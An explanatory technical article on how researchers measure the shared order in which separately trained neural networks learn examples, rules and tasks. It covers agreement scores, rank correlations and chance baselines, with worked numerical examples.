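# Shared learning order in neural networks: how it is measured, what causes it and what it predicts

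## What it means for networks to learn in the same order

Neural networks are computer programs that learn a task from examples. During training, a network gets some examples right before others. Networks that start from different random states and train separately on the same kind of data tend to learn the same things in a similar order, a tendency called shared learning order. *Let's Agree to Agree* (Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall, 2020) reported it in image classifiers, programs that assign a label such as "hamster" or "tree" to a picture. *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models* (Choshen, Hacohen and colleagues, 2021) reported it for English grammar in language models, programs that predict the next word of a text.

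Networks tend to learn the same items in the same order, although some items change places from one network to the next. Their speeds can differ, so one network may need three times as many training steps as another and still follow the same order.

### How training works, and why two runs end differently

A network computes its output from its input and a large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights. A formula called the loss turns the network's errors into a single number, and calculus gives the gradient, the direction in which a change of weights would raise the loss fastest. Gradient descent takes a small step the opposite way and repeats:

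$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \nabla L(w)$$

Here $w$ stands for the weights, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the step size. Computing the gradient over millions of examples at every step would take too long, so practitioners use stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a small random batch.

An epoch is one pass through all the training data. Image classifiers usually train for many epochs, but language models typically train for only one during pretraining, the long first stage in which they learn from a large body of text. Researchers therefore date events in pretraining by training step or by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) processed so far. A checkpoint is a copy of the network saved at one point in training. The Pythia suite, a family of open language models, has 154 checkpoints per run: one before training, ten at doubling intervals from step 1 to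 step 512, and one every 1,000 steps until step 143,000. Researchers need checkpoints to reconstruct the learning order afterwards, because they cannot tell from the final weights which skill the network learned first.

A large network can memorise its training set, so researchers hold back a test set that it never trains on. Both sets have a learning order, since a network may begin to classify a test picture correctly at epoch 12, for example, without having trained on it. Hacohen and colleagues found that the order was similar across networks in both sets.

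A network's architecture is the number and kind of its layers and how they connect. Networks with the same architecture can still differ in their starting weights and the make-up of their training batches, which are chosen at random and fixed by a number called the seed. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained 45 additional Pythia models, nine for each of five sizes, changing the seed but keeping the code, the data and all settings the same.

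Small random differences early in training can lead networks to different solutions. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) trained a network for a while, copied it, slightly changed the copy's weights, and then trained both on identical batches, so that the change was the only difference between them. Early in training, changing a single weight was enough to send the two networks to different end points. This sensitivity faded quickly as training went on. To check that the end points differed, the study blended the two sets of weights in varying proportions and measured the loss of each blend. The loss rose between the two end points, which means that the networks had reached separate solutions rather than slightly shifted versions of one.

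Two networks can compute exactly the same function with different weights. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, changes the list of weights but not the output, and a layer of just ten neurons allows 3,628,800 such arrangements. Comparing weights one by one is therefore a poor way to find out what two networks can do. Choshen and colleagues instead treat a network as a function and compare only its behaviour. It is surprising that networks learn in much the same order even though their weights develop differently.

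### Examples, rules and tasks

Researchers have put three sizes of unit in order: single examples, groups of examples that depend on one rule, and whole tasks.

A single example is either right or wrong at a given moment, so someone has to decide when it counts as learned. Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020), in *When Do Curricula Work?*, take the first epoch from which the network classifies the example correctly and never fails on it again. In symbols, for an example with true label $y$ and predicted label $\hat{y}(t)$ at epoch $t$, in a run of $T$ epochs,

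$$t_{\text{learned}} = \min \{\, t^* : \hat{y}(t) = y \ \text{ for all } \ t^* \le t \le T \,\}.$$

An example counts as learned only if the network never gets it wrong again, because a single correct answer could be chance. An untrained classifier choosing among ten labels is right about one time in ten.

Learning a grammatical rule is a matter of degree, measured by a model's accuracy on a test of that rule. Choshen and colleagues used BLiMP, a collection of 67 grammar tests with 1,000 minimal pairs each. One test includes the pair "Galileo had talked to Bell" and "This car had talked to Bell", and the model succeeds if it assigns the first sentence a higher probability. Random guessing gives 50% accuracy. The model's 67 accuracies at one checkpoint form its performance vector.

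*What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studies the order in which models learn whole tasks. Its 91 tasks include copying a string, turning "run" into "running", and composites such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". The paper dates each task by its emergence time, the first checkpoint at which accuracy passes a fixed threshold such as 80%. This rule is looser than the one for single images, because accuracy may fall afterwards. The dates are also coarse, because the checkpoints are roughly 20 billion tokens apart and tasks that emerge between the same two checkpoints get the same date.

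Networks that agree on large units may still disagree on small ones. For example, two language models can both reach 80% on the Galileo test at the same step but fail on different sentences. A shared order also does not make networks interchangeable. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared Pythia models that differed only in their random seed. They found that the models' next-token predictions grew less alike between about step 256 and step 2,000, even though every model kept improving.

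### Why accuracy cannot reveal the order

The usual way to follow training is to plot accuracy, the share of examples that a network gets right. Accuracy discards exactly the information needed here. Suppose that three networks classify the same six pictures:

| | Picture 1 | Picture 2 | Picture 3 | Picture 4 | Picture 5 | Picture 6 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network P | right | right | right | right | wrong | wrong | 4 of 6 |
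| Network Q | right | right | right | right | wrong | wrong | 4 of 6 |
| Network R | wrong | wrong | right | right | right | right | 4 of 6 |

Networks P, Q and R have the same accuracy. P and Q get the same pictures right, but P and R have only two correct answers in common. Choshen and colleagues give a linguistic example in which one model can produce only feminine nouns and another only plural ones, and the two may well have the same average score.

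To show that networks learn examples in the same order, we have to compare them throughout training, not just at one point. Hacohen and colleagues observed that networks rarely misclassify an example once they have learned to classify it correctly, so the set of correctly classified examples mostly grows. If two networks have nearly the same set whenever they reach the same accuracy, they must have learned the examples in nearly the same order.

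### Correlation and rank correlation

To say how similar two orders are, researchers use a correlation coefficient, a number between −1 and 1. Take five items and two networks, with invented epochs at which each network learned each item:

| Item | Network 1, epoch | Network 2, epoch | Rank in network 1 | Rank in network 2 | Difference $d$ | $d^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
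| B | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| C | 6 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 8 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 10 | 37 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The orders are the same except that B and C change places. Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ (rho), uses only the ranks. With $n$ items and no ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 2}{5 \times 24} = 0.9.$$

Identical orders give a ρ of 1, exactly reversed orders give −1, and unrelated orders give values around 0. With only five items, a ρ of 0.9 could still be luck, because five of the 120 possible orders match network 1 at least this well.

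Pearson's correlation, written $r$, uses the epochs themselves and measures how close the two columns come to a straight-line relation:

$$r = \frac{\sum (x-\bar{x})(y-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x-\bar{x})^2 \, \sum (y-\bar{y})^2}} = \frac{146}{\sqrt{40 \times 920}} \approx 0.76.$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are the epochs in the two networks, and $\bar{x} = 6$ and $\bar{y} = 10$ are their averages. The value is lower because network 2 took until epoch 37 to learn E. This delay doesn't affect the ranks, since E comes last in both networks. Spearman's coefficient therefore measures order more directly, and Liu and colleagues use it for emergence times. They treat all the tasks that a model never masters as tied for last. The short formula above doesn't hold when there are ties, so one computes Pearson's coefficient on the ranks instead.

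Choshen and colleagues correlate the performance vectors of two models at matching moments of training. They report Pearson's coefficient and add that Spearman's leads to similar conclusions. A high value means that both models handle the same rules well at that moment. Repeating the comparison at many checkpoints then gives the order.

### The order of learning and the order of showing

In curriculum learning, an engineer chooses the order in which to present training data, usually starting with easy examples. Learning order is an outcome of training and doesn't require such a schedule. Wu and colleagues call the order that arises under ordinary random sampling an "implicit curriculum".

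In standard pretraining, the mix of data stays the same throughout. *Humans and transformer LMs* (2026) therefore concludes that when linguistic abilities appear one after another, the cause must be a change inside the model rather than a change in the data. The data could still affect the order, because common constructions appear in more batches than rare ones and might be learned first for that reason alone.

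An explicit curriculum can change the order in which networks learn examples, known as the implicit curriculum. Wu and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled pictures, using only a fifth of the pictures for most of the training. The learning order stayed close to the ordinary one when they started with the easiest fifth, but the networks learned difficult pictures sooner when they started with the hardest.

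Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, found the learning order harder to change. They trained Pythia models on a fixed set of text samples sorted by linguistic measures such as word frequency, and saw the same sequence of training phases as with shuffled text. Sorting mainly changed how long each phase lasted. The two results are compatible because Elgaar and Amiri inferred the phases from 14 summary statistics of the weights, not from the skills the models had acquired, so they could have missed changes in the order of individual skills. Sorting by word frequency also put more computer code early and more web text late, so any effect is hard to attribute to linguistic difficulty alone.

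There is only weak evidence that training a network on examples in the order it would naturally learn them helps. Hacohen and colleagues built a curriculum from the order they had measured and saw no apparent benefit. Wu and colleagues tested 540 combinations of schedule and ordering and found no significant gain over ordinary training on standard image datasets, though easy-first schedules did help when training time was sharply reduced or some labels were corrupted. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) still describes the record of explicit curricula in deep networks as mixed.

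### A short history

The subject grew out of a debate about memorisation. By 2017 researchers knew that networks could fit pure noise, so they asked whether networks memorised real data in the same way. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, trained a small network for one epoch 100 times, each time with different starting weights and a different shuffling of the data. On real data, the networks classified many examples consistently right or consistently wrong across runs. On noise, examples differed much less in how often they were classified correctly, and the team concluded that networks learn simple patterns before they memorise. In 2020 Hacohen and colleagues followed the order through entire training runs, and Wu and colleagues compared it across 142 combinations of architecture and training method. Choshen and colleagues studied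 the order in which networks learn grammar a year later. Most work on whole pretraining runs dates from 2025 and 2026, because it depended on public collections of checkpoints. Van der Wal and colleagues compared fifty runs across seeds, and Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, examined over 1,400 checkpoints from three kinds of architecture. Liu and colleagues extended the question from word prediction to tasks. By August 2026 other researchers were building on the idea. *Logic Before Language* (2026) reports rank correlations between the task orders of models that had first trained on different formal material, such as logical derivations. *Small Models Scout Bottleneck Order for Large-Model Data Control* (2026) tests whether the order in which small models acquire skills can guide the choice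 of data for a larger model and make its training cheaper.

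## Measuring learning order in image and text classifiers

Hacohen and colleagues tracked learning on individual examples rather than overall accuracy. They trained many copies of a network and counted how many copies classified each image correctly at each point in training. The count uses only the networks' answers, so it works for classifiers of any design.

### From right and wrong answers to scores

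The experimenter trains $N$ copies of one architecture on one labelled dataset. Each copy gets its own random starting weights and random batches. After $e$ epochs, every copy classifies every example, and the experimenter records 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. The results form a table with a row for each copy and a column for each example. The experimenter repeats this for several values of $e$, from the start of training to its end. Hacohen and colleagues trained a separate group of copies from scratch for each training length in their histograms, usually seven lengths per dataset.

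The average of a row is the accuracy of one network. The average of a column is the example's TP-agreement (TP stands for "true positive"):

$$\mathrm{TPa}^e(x,y) = \frac{\#\{\, i : f_i^e(x)=y \,\}}{N}$$

Here $x$ is the picture, $y$ is its correct label, and $f_i^e(x)$ is the label that copy $i$ gives it after $e$ epochs. The sign # means the number of copies that meet the condition in braces, which is that the two labels match. If 20 of 25 copies classify a picture correctly, its TP-agreement is 0.8.

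TP-agreement treats all wrong answers alike. A hamster picture scores 0 if every copy calls it a tree, and it also scores 0 if the copies give it many different wrong labels. The agreement score separates these cases, because it is the share of copies that give the most popular label, right or wrong:

$$a^e(x)=\max_{k}\frac{\#\{\, i : f_i^e(x)=k \,\}}{N}$$

The agreement score doesn't use the correct label, so it can also be calculated for unlabeled pictures. However, it doesn't show whether the label the copies agree on is correct. A picture of a hamster that every copy calls a tree has a score of 1. In a task with only two labels, the score gives no information beyond TP-agreement, because there is only one wrong label to choose.

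Both scores describe a single moment. To put examples in order, Hacohen and colleagues average TP-agreement over the set $S_E$ of training lengths and call the result the accessibility score:

$$\mathrm{accessibility}(x,y)=\frac{1}{|S_E|}\sum_{e\in S_E}\mathrm{TPa}^e(x,y)$$

A picture that every copy learns early scores near 1, and one that no copy ever learns scores 0. The average discards the shape of the curve, so a score of about 0.5 can come from a picture that every copy learns halfway through training or from one that half the copies classify correctly from the start and the other half never learn. Accessibility therefore measures a shared order only if the copies rarely split this way, meaning TP-agreement is close to 0 or 1 most of the time.

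### One peak or two

Suppose four networks are tested on the same five pictures and each classifies three correctly, for an accuracy of 60%. The table shows each picture's TP-agreement when all four networks classify the same three correctly, and when each network's three correct pictures are drawn at random.

| | Picture A | Picture B | Picture C | Picture D | Picture E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
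| Same three pictures | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent, expected value | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Independent, one possible outcome | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Every row must average 0.6, but the spread differs. Networks that succeed on the same pictures produce a histogram with peaks at 0 and 1, while independent networks produce a single hump around their accuracy. Four networks are too few to tell these cases apart for any one picture, because four independent networks would all get it right 13% of the time ($0.6^4$). For 27 networks, the chance is about one in a million.

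Hacohen and colleagues put a number on the two-peaked shape with a bimodality score from the statistician Karl Pearson:

$$\text{bimodality} = \text{kurtosis} - \text{skewness}^2 - 1$$

The bimodality score uses standardised values, which are the original values minus their mean, divided by their standard deviation. Skewness is the average cube of the standardised values and measures lopsidedness. Kurtosis is their average fourth power, which grows when a few values lie far from the rest. Low bimodality scores indicate two peaks. If half the pictures score 0 and half score 1, the standardised values are −1 and 1, so skewness is 0, kurtosis is 1 and the bimodality score is 0. A Gaussian, or bell curve, has a skewness of 0 and a kurtosis of 3, which gives a bimodality score of 2.

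The squared skewness matters because the peaks are seldom equal. Most pictures are at 0 early in training and at 1 late in training. Subtracting the squared skewness keeps the score at 0 for any split between two values, including the three-to-two split in the top row of the table. The outcome in the bottom row scores about 0.88. However, the formula doesn't depend on where the peaks lie, so pictures split between 0.4 and 0.6 would also score 0, and one has to check the histogram as well.

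### Real pictures and real text

The largest experiment used ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Hacohen and colleagues trained 27 copies of ResNet-50, 22 of AlexNet and 6 of DenseNet. All three are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across a picture to detect local patterns.

Before training, the copies guess, and the TP-agreement scores form one hump around the chance level. Within a few epochs, and often after just one, the hump splits. Most pictures move to 0, where every copy gets them wrong, and a small group moves to 1. Accuracy then rises because pictures move from 0 to 1, with few in between at any moment. Simulated classifiers with the same accuracy but independent successes kept a single hump that shifted right. The agreement scores were also high, so the real networks mostly gave the same wrong labels as well as the same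 correct ones.

The team also followed individual pictures in a smaller dataset of 2,500 training images showing five kinds of small mammal, where random guessing gives a TP-agreement of 0.2. For some pictures, TP-agreement jumped from 0.2 to 1 within an epoch. For others, it fell to 0, then either stayed there or later rose to 1. For a negligible number, it rose close to 1 and then dropped to 0 for good.

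When TP-agreement falls to 0, no copy gives the correct label any more, which would happen if the copies had stopped using that label. Early in training, the networks seemed to use only some of the five labels, and only pictures from two classes reached a TP-agreement of 1. The other classes followed. Part of the shared order is therefore the order in which the networks learn the classes, and a correlation over all pictures mixes this with any order among pictures of the same class.

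Two peaks also appeared for handwritten digits, clothing, faces and the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, usually with 20 to 100 copies. On the small-mammal pictures, the result stayed qualitatively the same when the team varied the batch size from 1 to 2,500 and changed the learning rate, the starting weights and the functions inside the neurons. The pattern broke down only on artificial data and on real pictures with shuffled labels. *When Deep Classifiers Agree* (Pliushch, Mundt and colleagues, 2021) used a different measure of agreement and also found that agreement seemed independent of architecture.

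For text, Hacohen and colleagues trained 100 copies of a BiLSTM, a network that reads a passage word by word in both directions, to assign one of 20 programming-language tags to questions from the forum Stack Overflow. They used 39,000 questions for training and 1,000 for testing, and the histograms had two peaks on both sets. This is limited evidence for a claim about text because it comes from one dataset and one architecture, and the BiLSTM is an older design than today's language models.

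*Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) measures learning order in language models that learn which of two responses people prefer, a task much like classification with two labels. The study trained models of four sizes, each on ten subsets of the data, for a total of 40 runs. For each of 300 test pairs, it recorded the step at which the model's implied score for the preferred response exceeded that for the rejected one by a set margin. The order in which the pairs reached this margin was "remarkably consistent" across runs, although both the training pairs and the seed varied.

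### Different training data and unfamiliar pictures

Hacohen and colleagues tested whether networks might share a learning order because of some peculiarity of the images they all train on. They divided the training set of Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small clothing images, into 60 random parts of 1,000 images each. They trained a separate group of networks on each part and measured the accessibility of the same test images in every group. The scores correlated almost perfectly between groups. Since the groups had no training images in common, the order must depend on the kind of data and not on the particular images.

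The 60 parts were still random samples from one source. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) compared two runs trained on different data mixtures. The study used loss curves to estimate when the model learned each of 10,000 held-out examples, spread evenly over ten levels of difficulty. For 5,955 of them, learning fell within the observed part of both runs. The examples were learned in broadly the same order under both mixtures, but individual examples changed places, more so late in training. The wide range of difficulty makes broad agreement easier to obtain, because the easiest and hardest levels would keep their positions even if neighbouring examples were in random order.

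Hacohen and colleagues also tested their 27 ResNet-50 copies on pictures that belonged to none of the ImageNet classes used in training, including images of random pixels. No label could be correct for these pictures, so the team measured only agreement between the networks. Agreement was always higher than random labelling would produce. It was higher for pictures that looked more natural and more like the training data, and highest for ImageNet's own test pictures. The team suggested that low agreement could be used to detect unfamiliar inputs. The experiment shows which labels the networks share but not the order in which they learned them.

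### Comparing architectures at equal accuracy

Architectures learn at different speeds, so comparing them at the same epoch is misleading. Suppose that after ten epochs one network classifies 70% of the pictures correctly and another 40%. They must differ on at least 30% of the pictures, even if the slower network learns them in the same order. Hacohen and colleagues therefore compared two groups of networks at moments when their accuracies were within one percentage point of each other.

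At each matched moment, they took the most common label among the copies in a group as the group's answer. They then counted the pictures that both groups got right and those that only one group got right. If two groups were each 60% accurate and their errors were independent, both would be right on 36% of the pictures, and each would be the only one right on another 24%. For ResNet-50 and AlexNet on ImageNet, the number that both got right grew as accuracy rose, while the number that only one got right stayed low and roughly constant. Using the most common label hides disagreement within a group, because a picture counts the same whether the correct label barely wins or every copy chooses it.

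The AlexNet group stopped improving at about 60% accuracy, while the ResNet-50 group reached about 80%. Beyond 60%, ResNet-50 first learned the pictures that only the final AlexNet had been getting right, and then learned pictures that AlexNet never did. Ordinary networks likewise learned what weaker networks without non-linear operations learned before learning more.

Accessibility scores allow a comparison over the whole of training. A slower network has lower scores overall, but this need not reduce the correlation if the pictures keep their relative positions. These are the values of Pearson's $r$ that Hacohen and colleagues report:

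| Dataset | Groups compared | Correlation of accessibility scores |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 13 ResNet-50 and 13 other ResNet-50 | 0.99 |
| ImageNet | 27 ResNet-50 and 6 DenseNet | 0.97 |
| ImageNet | 27 ResNet-50 and 22 AlexNet | 0.87 |
| ImageNet | 22 AlexNet and 6 DenseNet | 0.87 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 small VGG and 19 VGG-19 | 0.83 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 small VGG and 20 VGG-19 | 0.78 |
| Small mammals | 100 small VGG and 100 still smaller ones | 0.82 |

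VGG-19 is another convolutional network, and the "small VGG" is a cut-down version with eight convolutional layers. ResNet-50 and DenseNet have similar final error rates on ImageNet, 24% and 27%, and nearly the same learning order. AlexNet, which ends at 45%, matches their order less closely. AdaBoost, a learning method that is not a neural network, matched the networks' order much less closely. Every network in the table is convolutional, so the table cannot show whether other designs share this order.

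### The same path through the space of predictions

Counting right and wrong answers ignores confidence, so a network that gives the correct class a probability of 51% scores the same as one that gives it 99%. In *The training process of many deep networks explores the same low-dimensional manifold*, Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2024) compared the predicted probabilities instead, and included non-convolutional networks.

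They treated a network at one checkpoint as the full list of probabilities that it assigns to every class for every picture. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures and ten classes, the list is a point in a space of 450,000 dimensions, since each picture's ten probabilities add up to 1 and the tenth follows from the other nine. The distance between networks $u$ and $v$ is the Bhattacharyya distance, averaged over $M$ pictures:

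$$d_B(P_u,P_v) = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{n=1}^{M}\log\sum_{c}\sqrt{p_u^n(c)\,p_v^n(c)}$$

Here $p_u^n(c)$ is the probability that network $u$ gives to class $c$ for picture $n$. Identical predictions have a distance of 0. For a single picture with two classes, a 90–10 prediction is about 0.11 from a 50–50 prediction and about 0.51 from a 10–90 prediction.

Training starts near a point that the study calls ignorance, where every class has the same probability, and heads for the truth, where the correct class always has probability 1. Because networks cover this ground at different speeds, Mao and colleagues matched them by a measure called progress instead of by epoch. They drew the shortest path from ignorance $P_0$ to truth $P_*$ and found the point on it nearest to the network:

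$$s_w = \underset{\alpha\in[0,1]}{\operatorname{argmin}}\; d_G\left(P_w, P^{\alpha}_{0,*}\right)$$

Here $P^{\alpha}_{0,*}$ is the point a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the shortest path, and $d_G$ is the distance along the curved surface on which these probabilities lie. The distance between two training runs is the average of $d_B$ over pairs of checkpoints with equal progress. The reasoning is the same as for comparing runs at equal accuracy, and progress closely tracks training error ($R^2 = 0.95$).

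The CIFAR-10 experiment covered 2,296 configurations that varied in architecture, size, training algorithm, batch size, data augmentation and seed. With about 70 checkpoints per run, it produced 151,407 points. The architectures included fully connected networks, whose structure does not encode which pixels are adjacent, and vision transformers, which split an image into patches and compute how the patches relate to one another. A smaller ImageNet experiment compared two sizes of ResNet with a vision transformer at 792 checkpoints.

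Mao and colleagues then asked how many dimensions these points really occupy. They used a relative of principal component analysis that works from the table of distances between points and finds the directions that account for most of it. The share that the top $d$ directions preserve, called explained stress, is

$$1-\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{k>d}\Lambda_k^2}{\sum_{k}\Lambda_k^2}}$$

where $\Lambda_k$ is the weight of direction $k$. Three directions preserved 76% on CIFAR-10 and 84% on ImageNet, and fifty preserved 98% and 96%. Training runs that could have wandered anywhere in 450,000 dimensions stayed close to one thin surface.

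The runs deviated from the shortest path, along which all pictures would improve at the same rate. Mao and colleagues suggest that this happens because networks learn easy pictures early and confusing ones late. To support this, they rebuilt the map from four points: ignorance, truth, and the average predictions of networks early and late in training. The rebuilt map preserved the distances between networks about as well as the map built from all the points. They also propose that the surface has few dimensions because different networks fit the same easy pictures first and the same hard ones last, citing Hacohen and colleagues for this order. The evidence is indirect, since a map of distances doesn't show which pictures networks learn first, and two runs that are close together on it can still differ on a few pictures.

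The shared order extends only partly across architectures. Architecture separated the training paths more than any other factor, followed by the training algorithm and batch size. Convolutional networks formed one cluster, and fully connected networks and vision transformers another. Within each cluster, networks at equal progress were about 0.1 apart on average, compared with about 1.15 between ignorance and truth. Paths differed more on test pictures, where three directions preserved only 63% of the distances. Some runs temporarily left the common surface, mostly early in training with very large batches or later with the Adam training algorithm.

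The size of a network mattered much less than its type. A large residual network (the family that includes ResNet-50) followed nearly the same path as a small one but covered more of it in the same number of training steps. This fits the nested pattern, in which the stronger network learns the pictures the weaker one learns before it learns others. *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (2025) attributes the small number of dimensions the paths occupy to the task rather than to a lack of flexibility in the networks.

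### How much a single run reveals

The correlation of 0.99 between two groups of ResNet-50 compares averages over 13 networks, and two single networks match less closely. If each run's score is a shared value plus independent noise of the same size, the Spearman–Brown formula relates the correlation $r_1$ between single runs to the correlation $r_n$ between averages of $n$ runs:

$$r_n = \frac{n\,r_1}{1+(n-1)\,r_1}$$

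With $n = 13$, a correlation of 0.88 between single runs is enough to give a correlation of 0.99 between the averages. The 0.99 therefore shows that the average order is stable, but the order can still differ considerably from one run to the next.

Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, measured how much difficulty scores vary between training runs, using 40 runs of ResNet-20, a small residual network, on CIFAR-10. They scored every training picture in several ways, including its average accuracy over training and the epoch after which the network never misclassified it. Even when scores were averaged over five runs, a typical picture's rank differed by 3% to 10% of the dataset between two such averages. When the pictures were split into an easier and a harder half, 5% to 20% of them changed halves. Hard pictures generally varied more than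 easy ones.

The different scores nevertheless ranked the pictures similarly, and a single principal component accounted for about 85% of the variation in the scores. However, the measured difficulty of most pictures depended on the network's architecture. For most scores, the eight pictures most sensitive to architecture were enough to tell VGG-16 from ResNet-20 without error.

Evidence from 2026 extends the question to fine-tuning, in which a network that has already trained on one dataset continues on another. Daga and Ramu (2026), in *Not All Forgetting Is Equal*, fine-tuned ResNet-18 and a vision transformer called DeiT-Small on retinal scans and on photographs of 200 bird species. They trained each combination with ten seeds and recorded the first epoch at which a network classified each picture correctly. Spearman's correlation between single runs, averaged over all pairs of seeds,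 was:

| Data | ResNet-18 | DeiT-Small |
|---|---|---|
| Retinal scans | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| Birds | 0.52 | 0.56 |

The order is thus at least as reproducible in the vision transformer as in the convolutional network. The correlations are far below 0.99, but much of the gap could come from comparing single runs rather than averages. By the Spearman–Brown formula, correlations of 0.41 and 0.72 would rise to roughly 0.90 and 0.97 for averages of 13 runs. The first correct answer is also a noisy measure of when a network learns a picture, because it may be a lucky guess. In addition, fine-tuned networks learn most pictures within a few epochs, which leaves smaller differences in learning time to rank.

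Daga and Ramu compared forgetting in ResNet-18 and DeiT-Small by fitting a rate of forgetting to each picture's record of right and wrong answers. The rates correlated at 0.37 to 0.59 between runs of the same architecture, but the correlation between the two architectures was only 0.30 for the scans and 0.19 for the birds. The fitted curve described the records poorly, so the rates give only a coarse ranking of how easily each picture is forgotten. More than half of the pictures were never forgotten after their first correct classification, and the networks usually relearned the forgotten ones within an epoch or two.

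An earlier version of the same study reported that forgetting was not reproducible, with correlations between 0.002 and 0.137. It had matched pictures by their position in the training list, but each seed produced a different list, so it correlated the records of unrelated pictures. When Daga and Ramu matched the same records by image file, the correlations rose to between 0.35 and 0.53.

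## Checking that agreement exceeds chance

Accurate networks agree on most pictures even if they learned them in completely different orders. If two networks are each wrong on 10% of the pictures, their errors cover at most 20%, so both are right on at least 80%. Researchers need to know how much agreement accuracy alone would produce before they treat agreement as evidence of a shared order.

### Three baselines

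Take five networks, each with 90% accuracy. Their overlap is smallest when each network fails on a different tenth of the pictures. Together they then fail on half the pictures, and all five are right on the other half. Pliushch and colleagues call this minimum the lower bound. For $K$ networks with accuracies $a_1,\dots,a_K$, it is

$$\text{lower bound} = 1-\min\left(\sum_{k=1}^{K}(1-a_k),\;1\right)$$

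For five equally accurate networks, the bound stays at 0 until accuracy passes 80%. Until then, any overlap exceeds the bound, so the test is easy to pass.

A stricter test compares the overlap with what we would expect if the networks' errors were independent. Five networks that are each right on 90% of pictures would then all be right on about $0.9^5$, or 59%, of them. Only overlap above 59% is evidence that the networks tend to succeed on the same pictures, and so that they share a learning order.

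The simulated classifiers of Hacohen and colleagues, whose TP-agreement (the share of networks that get a picture right) formed a single hump, were random lists of right and wrong answers with the same accuracy as the real networks. For the five networks at 90%, the pictures would divide as follows:

| | All five right | Four right | Three right | Two or fewer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors never coincide | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
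| Independent errors | 59.0% | 32.8% | 7.3% | 0.9% |
| Identical errors | 90% | 0% | 0% | 10% |

On a test set of 10,000 pictures, sampling noise moves the 59% overlap expected by chance by only about half a percentage point. An overlap of 62% would therefore be clearly above chance, but still much closer to independent errors than to identical ones. Because a test set this large can reveal even a small excess, the size of the excess matters more than whether there is one.

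Real networks agree much more often than chance predicts. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared all 2,145 pairs of 66 ImageNet classifiers. On average, the two classifiers in a pair were both right or both wrong on 85% of the pictures. Independent classifiers with the same accuracies would be expected to match on 62%.

### Counting only unanimous successes

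Pliushch and colleagues also proposed a stricter measure of agreement than TP-agreement. At each epoch, they divide the number of pictures that every network gets right by the number that at least one network gets right:

$$\text{strict agreement}=\frac{\#\{\text{pictures all networks get right}\}}{\#\{\text{pictures any network gets right}\}}$$

For the five networks at 90%, this measure is 100% if their errors are identical and 59% if they are independent, and its lowest possible value is 50%. One network that disagrees with the rest removes a picture from the numerator, so the measure falls as the group grows. Ten independent networks at 90% would give 35%, so values from groups of different sizes are not comparable.

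On CIFAR-10, the team trained LeNet5, VGG16, ResNet50 and DenseNet121 for 60 epochs each. LeNet5 is a small early convolutional network, and the others are much deeper. Agreement across the four architectures rose clearly above the lower bound and looked similar to agreement among five copies of DenseNet121. For the DenseNet121 copies, agreement exceeded the lower bound by the most in the early epochs, before accuracy levelled off. Comparing architectures at the same epoch is a demanding test because the score cannot exceed the lowest accuracy divided by the highest. A slow network therefore lowers the score even if all four learn in the same order.

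Agreement also exceeded the product of the networks' accuracies, which Pliushch and colleagues used as their independence baseline. This baseline is slightly too low, because strict agreement excludes pictures that every network gets wrong from its denominator. For two independent networks at 50% accuracy, the product is 25% but strict agreement is 33%. With four or five networks, the difference is negligible.

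### Cohen's kappa

Strict agreement ignores pictures that every network gets wrong. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use to compare two people's judgements, counts shared failures as well as shared successes and subtracts the agreement due to chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}},\qquad c_{\text{exp}}=p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of pictures on which two networks are both right or both wrong, $p_1$ and $p_2$ are their accuracies, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share that independence predicts. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. Suppose that two networks with 90% accuracy agree on 94% of the pictures:

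| | Both right | Both wrong | Only one right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 87% | 7% | 6% |
| Independent | 81% | 1% | 18% |

Chance agreement is 82%, so kappa is $(0.94-0.82)/(1-0.82)\approx 0.67$. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) interpret kappa for two equally accurate networks as the share of answers that one would have to copy from the other to produce the observed agreement, if it answered the rest independently. Here that share is about two thirds.

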